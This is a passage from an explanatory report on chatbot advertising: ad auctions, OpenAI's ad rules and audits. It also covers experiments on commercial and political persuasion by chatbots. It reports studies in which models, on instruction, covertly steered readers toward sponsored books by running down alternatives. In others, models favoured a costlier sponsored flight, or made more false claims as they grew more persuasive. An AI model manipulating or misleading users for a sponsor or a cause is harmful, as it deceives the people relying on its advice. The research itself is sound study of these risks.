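Each candidate ad must pass checks for eligibility, relevance and how likely people are to engage with it. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates. An auction, not the language model, then sets the placement and price. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the winning ad in a labelled unit below its reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

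Qiu and Mei describe the auction as a relevance-weighted, second-price one. OpenAI has not published the exact formula, but a standard version works like this:

score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

In an invented auction, the Miramar, the hotel above the bars, bids $4 per click. The system gives it a relevance of 0.5 because the traveller asked for quiet. The Alba bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8. The Miramar's score is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the Alba's is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the Alba wins despite its lower bid. It pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched the Miramar's score. To win, the Miramar would have needed to bid more than $4.80.

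Weighting bids by relevance makes it expensive to promote an unsuitable product, which helps users as long as relevance measures suitability. If the score also rewards ads that people are likely to click, an eye-catching ad could beat a more suitable one. When an auction sells a single place and charges the second price, an advertiser gains nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to it. This isn't generally true when several places are for sale, and MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has begun testing ad units with more than one advertiser.

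This is close to the market that Chaudhary and Penn predicted, because companies are bidding to reach people who have just told an assistant what they intend to do. But the winning bidder's ad appears in a box below the answer, and the payment doesn't change what the assistant says. OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate figures, such as total views and clicks.

### Answer independence and the advertising rules

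OpenAI's rule of answer independence is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company says it optimises those answers for helpfulness, labels every ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. According to EconoTimes, the advertising services, models and code are also separate from the system that writes the reply, so a failure on the advertising side does not delay the answer.

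If the description is accurate, a hotel cannot immediately change the chatbot's answers by raising its bid. But money could affect answers more slowly if post-training rewarded clicks, as it rewarded bookings in the earlier example. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise to optimise for helpfulness rules out such training, but outsiders cannot inspect the training to check that OpenAI keeps its promise.

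OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar ads for or against candidates, parties, referendums, public policies and positions on contested social issues. They also bar ads that encourage or discourage voting, and all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. A campaign therefore cannot buy ad space under an answer and must rely on the methods of writing for chatbots described earlier. OpenAI calls political ads "currently" disallowed, so it has not promised to exclude them permanently.

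OpenAI also restricts where ads may appear. In February, it promised to keep them away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The November policies are narrower. They exclude conversations that involve political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning, and those about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. They also exclude conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Approved US advertisers may now promote products such as dietary supplements, health insurance, credit cards and personal loans. The rules seem to allow a supplement ad under a general question about vitamins, but not under one from a user who describes a serious illness. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and mid-August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health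 & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

Automated systems do most of the ad reviewing, and people handle some of the harder cases. OpenAI concedes that a prohibited ad may sometimes get through. NYU Stern doubts that a language model can reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

### What outsiders have checked

Researchers can check where ads appear, how OpenAI labels them and who sees them. The largest academic test is "The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads", which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August. Three of the four discussed it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). The study used 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics.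 The researchers ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and usually promoted a company rather than a particular product.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income, which would compound to about 18% for an additional $10,000 if the same ratio holds across the larger gap. The researchers could not tell whether the income difference came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or differences in the simulated conversations. They found no statistically significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

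SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on about 26% of them. Search Engine Land reports that every ad appeared below the answer and that about one in seven was effectively unrelated to the question. The two studies chose their questions differently, so their figures for how often ads appear are not comparable. Both confirm that OpenAI keeps ads below the answers, but neither tested whether those answers favoured advertisers.

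A researcher could test this by asking the same shopping questions hundreds of times from two free accounts, one with ads and one without, and counting how often the answers name companies that advertise. If both accounts used the same model, a consistent difference would suggest the ads were influencing the answers. But no difference would not rule out a bias toward advertisers in OpenAI's models, since any bias built in during training would affect both accounts equally.

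Even this test would take a lot of work. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when a request was repeated. OpenAI's interface for programmers is the easiest to test in bulk, but it is a poor substitute for the app, because the two shared on average only 12% of their source websites for the same question. ChatGPT also stated a personal preference, such as which phone it would buy, in 79% of the responses that recommended products, against 7% for Google's Gemini. A bias in such direct advice could matter more than one in a neutral list, though the stated preferences are not evidence of payment.

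### How the other providers compare

Qiu and Mei compared the providers' official positions as of May 2026. The table draws on their comparison, with OpenAI's rules as of November.

| Service | Commercial content | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the free and Go plans | Below the answer, which OpenAI says ads do not influence |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads from Google's existing search and shopping campaigns | Above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summary |
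| Microsoft Copilot | Ads chosen using the whole conversation in a session | Below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains why the ad is there |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping, but no disclosed paid placement | Conversations may influence the ads shown on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product cards with a way to buy | An algorithm ranks products, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
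| Claude | None | Anthropic promises no sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placements |

Google places ads closest to the generated text. An ad inside an AI summary can be labeled, but readers have fewer cues to tell it from the answer than when it appears in a separate box underneath. SE Ranking found ads on about 29% of commercial queries in Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, slightly more than in ChatGPT. A count for the Christmas shopping season found that ads in Google's AI answers were concentrated in clothing and electronics (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*). In January, however, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

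A provider can make money from a conversation without putting an ad in it, as Meta does. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. The answer may be entirely honest, but the user has revealed an intention that Meta can use to sell advertising, and may not connect the ad to the question.

### Auctions over the text itself

Researchers have designed systems in which advertisers' bids would influence the words a model writes. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, describes the best-known one, a token auction. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that favors the text the advertiser wants. The auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to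 higher bids.

Suppose that an ad so far reads "For a quiet night in Lisbon, try the". The Alba's model gives the name "Alba" a probability of 0.8, and a rival advertiser's model gives it 0.2. The Alba bids 1 and the rival bids 3. The blended probability is

(1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 3) = 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35.

The program picks a token using the blended probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the Alba raised its bid to 3, the probability of its name would rise to 0.50. The program can get the same probabilities by choosing one advertiser's model at random, with odds proportional to the bids, and letting that model write the next token.

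The payments adapt the second-price rule. With the random draw held fixed, the next token switches to one the advertiser prefers when its bid reaches a threshold. The payment depends on that threshold, and an advertiser whose bid does not improve the text from its point of view pays nothing. This requires monotonicity, Dütting and colleagues' term for the condition that a higher bid never moves the text further from what the advertiser wants. The simple average above meets this condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not.

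The researchers demonstrated the idea with invented companies and a modified version of Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. As Alpha Airlines' share of the total bids fell from 100% to zero, the text changed from an ad for the airline to a joint ad with Beta Resort, and then to an ad for the resort alone. Two competing hotels did not share an ad, and the text switched from one to the other when their bids were about equal. Near that point, the simple average produced a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed in the example.

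Dütting and colleagues intended the auction for advertising space, which could be a labelled part of a chatbot's screen, where it wouldn't affect the answer. If the auction were used to write the answer itself, labelling would be very difficult, because every word would come from a blend of interests and no particular sentence would be the ad. The formula also gives no weight to what a model would have written without advertisers' influence, although a provider could add its own model to the average.

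Other proposals need less access to the model's workings. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) describes a design in which advertisers bid on a finished output instead of each token. Dütting and colleagues mention later work in which a system merges an ordinary answer with an ad and advertisers bid on the combined text. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented commercial system that auctions sponsored content within the text of its answers.

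A provider could sell its answers without an auction by adding an instruction to the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a gentle nudge from the operator led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper also reports that, in twelve models, a short request from the user for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations. The experiment shows that many models will favour a sponsor if the provider asks, so the separation between ads and answers depends on the provider's choices. How far such recommendations change what people buy is a separate question.

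### Will the separation last?

Providers have a commercial reason to keep ads out of their answers, because people who stop trusting a chatbot's advice may stop asking for it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested ads placed in chatbot responses. Once participants learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the responses less. OpenAI has more to lose than an ordinary website because it also sells subscriptions, and people use the same assistant for work and personal problems. It said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it included no figures in the announcement.

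Technology and business writer John Battelle is more sceptical in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). He compares the small, harmless-looking links to the first ads on Google and Facebook, and expects them to develop into a far more sophisticated business. He points out that OpenAI reserves the right to add new formats and ways for companies to interact with users. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* argues that the most effective ad is one nobody recognises as an ad, so advertisers will always push to make ads harder to recognise.

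Early results add to this pressure. Online shops earn $0.89 from a visit through a ChatGPT ad and $2.45 from a visit through a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026). Rijo calculates that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google, but one known account paid $1.72. One account isn't enough to establish typical prices, and OpenAI cites a retailer that earned three times what it spent. But if the gap is widespread, OpenAI will have to lower its prices, improve its ad matching or offer more persuasive formats.

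OpenAI is already testing new formats. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user click on an ad and chat with an agent sponsored by the business. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Neither format breaks the rule of answer independence, since OpenAI labels the picture ads and keeps them apart from the user's image, and the sponsored conversation begins only after a click. But a Sponsored Agent lets an advertiser try to persuade the user in conversation, which a box with a link cannot do.

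A weakness in the argument from trust is that users cannot punish a provider for a bias they never learn about. The participants in *Ads that Talk Back* objected after someone told them about the ads. Secretly putting a paid sentence in millions of answers would be risky, because employees and advertisers would know about it and could reveal it. A post-training reward that slightly favoured shopping would involve fewer people and leave no invoice. The labelled ad box is therefore likely to last longer than the restrictions around it, which OpenAI has already publicly loosened several times.

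## How far can a chatbot change what people buy?

A chatbot told to sell a product can change what many people choose, at least when little is at stake and they have nowhere else to look. It has much less effect if it only puts the product first in a list. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence for both findings, from two linked experiments.

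### Choosing an e-book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

The study had five groups of about 400 people. One used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first without labeling them as sponsored. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families. For the first chat group, the sponsored book came first in a row of recommendations, but the chatbot described every book neutrally. For the second, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick sponsored books. The third chat group got the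 same persuasion, but with a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them. For the fourth, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Steering effect | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.4 points | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 6.8 points | 3.6% |
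| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 points | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.5 points | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 points | 9.5% |

No group used an unmodified chatbot, but the baseline can be calculated because sponsorship was random. Each catalogue search gave the chatbot five books, one of them sponsored. If the chatbot had ignored sponsorship, the book a reader picked would have had a one-in-five chance of being the sponsored one, however strong the reader's tastes. The steering effect of active persuasion is therefore 0.612 − 0.20 = 0.412, or 41.2 percentage points.

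Moving from the search page to the chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. The five models did not differ significantly, so this ability does not seem limited to one company's product.

Salvi and colleagues stress that the rate with persuasion was nearly triple the rate for search. That comparison may exaggerate the chatbot's advantage over existing advertising, because the search placement hardly worked. Its 22.4% rate is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, whereas businesses pay a lot for the top places in real search results, presumably because those places bring in customers.

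### How the models sold the books

The researchers classified what the models wrote about each book. Under active persuasion, the models used glowing language about sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than about the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often, and wrote roughly 67 more words about them. They rarely made outright false claims.

The models also talked down the unsponsored books, adding caveats or warnings 55 points more often and giving flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether a reader chose a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. This is a correlation, because the study didn't control when the models used each tactic. A reader who was already leaning towards the sponsored book might have drawn different language from the model. But the pattern resembles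 the biased emphasis in the Lisbon example, where an assistant can sell the Miramar by calling the Alba "a long way out".

When told to conceal their aim, the models described unsponsored books more fully and personalised their praise less. This halved the steering effect, from 41.2 to 20.7 points, but the effect was still much larger than that of placement alone.

### Labels and detection

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

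The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have helped a little, since the study had only enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The labelled group's low detection score is hard to interpret, because someone can see a "Sponsored" label without thinking of the chatbot's advice as biased. The label shows which book the chatbot is promoting, but not that the chatbot has described the other four unfairly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics, and it significantly reduced how far people's beliefs moved.

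### Did people want the books they chose?

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models truly convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

A less dramatic explanation is that steered readers usually swapped one well-liked book for another, since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books and sponsorship was random. Someone with no strong preference among five good novels can take the chatbot's suggestion and value it as much as any other. Most participants were not very attached to their choice, since about two thirds preferred a dollar to the book, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

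The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. These people wanted the same book less once they knew how they had come to choose it. The share fell by 3.2 points in the chat group without persuasion and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The labelled group changed its mind as much as the other persuasion groups, which suggests that the labels had not told people what they learned afterwards.

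The experiment therefore shows a large change in choices, and a smaller group of people who disowned their choice when they learned about the steering. It cannot show a lasting change in preferences, because it ended after a single session of about 11 minutes. It would be evidence of a lasting change if, for example, steered readers later bought more books of the same kind without the chatbot.

Some conditions of the study also made persuasion easier. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. People choosing a laptop or a mortgage have more reason to check. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could promote products that suit each user, which might work better. Repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious.

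### When buyers know about the seller

An earlier experiment found a substantial effect even though participants knew the chatbot served a seller. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues asked 528 people in Britain to chat with a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes and then choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one book or the other but not to lie.

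Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants. This figure comes from comparing two steered assistants with each other, so it adds the effect of pushing people towards one book to the effect of pushing them towards the other. The steering effect as defined earlier is therefore smaller, averaging 36 ÷ 2 = 18 percentage points in each direction. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41 points for e-books, because the choice was hypothetical and between only two books.

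One of the published conversations shows how an assistant can steer a user without lying. The user says they like fantasy and crime novels, and the assistant admits that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats and raining fish, is closer to fantasy. It then asks whether the user enjoys trying new things. When the user says yes, it recommends the realistic *Norwegian Wood* to suit their "adventurous spirit" rather than their stated taste.

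About 39% of participants failed to notice the steering. Those who did notice were still more likely to choose the book the assistant favoured, which supports Klenk's view that recognising an influence does not always stop it from working.

### Ads woven into answers

A chatbot can also mention a product while helping with something else. In *GenAI Advertising*, an earlier version of *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that could insert relevant brands into its answers, and had 179 people use it for writing and planning tasks. Some versions had no ads, some had unlabelled ads and some had ads with a small "Sponsored" link.

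With GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four people clicked on it. The ads were sometimes clumsy, as when the chatbot put a plug for the design service Canva into a teacher's cover letter. Each version had only about 30 users, and the study measured opinions, not sales.

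An ad's position also affects how readers respond to it. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer. They collected 18,576 human judgements comparing these versions. Readers disliked ads at the front. They preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer and labelled ads after it.

Readers said they would be most likely to click on an ad placed after the answer, whether or not it was labeled. If real clicks follow the same pattern, a provider that charges per click has a commercial reason to keep ads out of the answer itself, as OpenAI does. But an ad written into the answer may influence people who never click. Ai and colleagues did not measure clicks or purchases.

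### Smaller effects in ordinary use

Chatbots do not normally talk like salespeople. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) searched GPT models' first replies to 279 user requests for recommendations from 2023 to 2025 and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Tannenbaum's company is commercially associated with an AI sales agent, and a search for set phrases can miss other kinds of selling. But the result fits the e-book experiment, in which the models became persuasive only when instructed.

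*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked what people did on the web after an ordinary chatbot recommendation. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, and they used a panel of people who had agreed to share their browsing and conversations. When a chatbot recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the share of users who searched for it on Google within a week rose from the usual 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share who visited a shop's page for it rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for similar brands that the answer did not name hardly changed.

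These increases are small in percentage points, but they more than double the usual rates and could matter a great deal to a brand that millions of answers mention. Whether a brand was named first, second or third made little difference, much as putting an e-book first in the row had little effect. Since nobody randomly assigned the recommendations, some users may have had a reason to look for the brand anyway. The panel also did not record purchases, and the figures concern the effect of mentioning a brand at all, not of slanting an answer.

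People can also like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups (£25.80, £28.30 and £30.40).

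This may be because the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's mind. When asked directly how to split the money, the model gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversations, it adapted to what people already wanted to do, so the donations it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The study shows that trust in a chatbot does not change behaviour by itself, but it did not test what happens when a provider uses that trust to promote something.

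Users sometimes resist AI persuasion. An experiment by Matthew Farmer and Dustin Harding, which Tannenbaum cites, found that obvious signs of a profit motive could make people willing to pay less for products recommended by an AI than for those recommended by a human. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchases by over 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). Most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2019, and the high ratings in the donation study suggest that attitudes have changed. The e-book participants also mostly followed the chatbot despite the labels.

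### Telling help from harm

A recommendation that changes what someone buys may help them. A shopper may not know which features matter, or may have thousands of products to choose from. An assistant can suggest a short list based on a vague request and point out drawbacks that a seller would prefer to hide. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a small usability study, six of seven people said they would use or try a product-advice chatbot, and four of them mentioned saving time or effort. Two participants said a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive products.

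Economic theory does not settle whether shoppers gain overall from using an assistant. In the model from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant always raises consumer surplus (what products are worth to buyers, minus what they pay) with one selection of products on a platform, but can lower it with another. Shoppers may not gain even if prices fall, because the assistant also changes which products they buy.

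To tell whether a chatbot helped or harmed people, researchers would need to know what those people wanted before using it. They could ask travellers to rate the importance of quiet, price and distance, and later score each booking against those ratings. They would also need to compare bookings made with a steered assistant, an unsteered assistant and no assistant. In an invented example, the average booking scores 60 out of 100 without an assistant, 75 with an unsteered one and 68 with a steered one. Users of the steered assistant do better than they would with none and may be quite satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would not show that steering lowered their average score by 7 points.

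Scores like these would miss needs that people discover during a conversation, so researchers should also check later whether buyers returned the product, complained or would choose it again with full information. Companies can run large trials of this kind. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes one in which an online retail platform tested a chatbot on 44,000 customers who had asked questions before buying.

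In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) has already used part of this design, but with algorithms that do not converse. Schleef measured people's preferences, then had them choose with an algorithm's help. They chose options of higher expected value with an unbiased algorithm than with a biased one. They were willing to pay for better recommendations, but on average they offered only 15 cents more for each extra dollar they stood to gain. Schleef thinks platforms might still make money by charging for better recommendations. But if people undervalue honest advice from chatbots to the same degree, a provider could often earn more by selling influence to advertisers than by selling unbiased answers to users.

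## How far can a chatbot change political opinions when it argues openly?

A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate or a policy can change many people's survey answers, but the size of the change varies widely with the subject. Its arguments about Donald Trump move the average American by only a point or two on a 100-point scale, while its arguments about a less familiar policy often move people by ten points or more. These figures come from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a randomly assigned chatbot and survey their views before and after.

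### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American study, each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be polite and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's concerns. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

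Participants rated their preference from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other) and said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to opposing chatbots.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gain in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1%, Trump 2.2% |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4%, Poilievre 9.8% |
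| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5%, Nawrocki 6.3% |

Gains in votes are given in percentage points. The Canadian figures come from the half of participants whose chatbot could use every kind of argument, and the Polish figures come from the quarter whose chatbot could do so. As in the experiment with the two Murakami novels, each gap adds a shift in one direction to a shift in the other, so a single chatbot moved preferences by about 5 points in Canada and Poland and about 1.4 points in the United States.

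Most of the movement came from people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Supporters had less room to move on the 100-point scale, but in the American study they became 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote. The researchers had also told each chatbot to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but those supporters' stated likelihood of voting did not fall.

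About a third of the American effect remained after 41 days. That left the two groups roughly one point apart, which could matter in a very close election if the conversations reached enough voters.

The largest effects were on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without an extreme opinion, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Compared with a control group, 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, and 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. These groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Opinions about cannabis hardly changed, so the chatbot seems to have persuaded people about the measure without changing their views on drugs in general.

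Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a chatbot could tell them little new. This would explain why the same method changed opinions about psychedelics so much more, but the experiments also differed in country, date and design, and none deliberately varied how much people already knew.

Political advertising usually changes opinions less than chatbots do. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. 404 Media reports that the chatbot's effect on likely Trump voters was four times that of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. The advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different participants, so this ratio is only approximate.

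### Which changes make a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. They ran three experiments in Britain with 19 models, 707 political positions and 76,977 participants, though anyone who joined two experiments would count twice in that total. People talked to a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had had no persuasive conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

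The table shows a chatbot's effect on the 100-point scale without each change, and how many points the change added. The figures come from the manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues accepted by *Science*.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
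| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The estimate for computing power comes from a line that the researchers fitted across all the models:

added effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. So a provider can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive without building a larger model.

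The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations gave no significant improvement. A campaign or a foreign government could use the same selection method with a downloaded model, and no provider's safety rules would stop it.

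### More facts, and more false ones

The researchers also gave the chatbots eight different instructions for how to argue. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

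Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and 75% across the commercial models.

Most claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the chatbots became more persuasive. With the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, whereas the average chatbot made 5.6 claims,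 16% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from

5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 to 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs short of true ones. Users still can't check 22 claims in nine minutes, so even when a chatbot is open about which side it is on, they may be unable to weigh what it tells them.

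Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, although the researchers had told both to be truthful. An AI system did most of the fact-checking and might have been politically biased, but a politically balanced group of people also checked some of the American claims. A persuasive chatbot could therefore misinform one party's voters more than another's even if its provider treated both parties alike.

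### Why information does more than tailoring

Someone who has held a political opinion for years knows the usual arguments against it, but may never have seen a particular statistic or heard how a policy worked elsewhere. New information gives them a reason to reconsider, and a chatbot can produce it within seconds on almost any subject, which few human canvassers can do. Knowing that the user is a 45-year-old Conservative only helps the chatbot choose between arguments. If most arguments work about equally well on most people, that choice makes little difference.

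Lin and colleagues removed the chatbot's persuasion strategies one at a time. When they told it to avoid facts, the gap between the effects of opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, when they told it not to personalise its arguments, the gap fell only to 8.4, a change that could be due to chance. Their results conflict with theories of politically motivated reasoning, according to which people dismiss facts that threaten their political loyalties.

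The published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* shows that the instruction for the chatbot to avoid facts also banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking". One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers may therefore have measured how much persuasion depends on being able to reason at all, rather than on facts alone.

Even a chatbot that starts with no information about the user can adapt to what they say during the conversation. If someone objects that a higher minimum wage would close their local café, the chatbot can address the effect on cafés. In the American election study, answering people's own arguments was associated with greater persuasion. Experiments that give the chatbot a user's age or party therefore measure only how much those details add to this adaptation.

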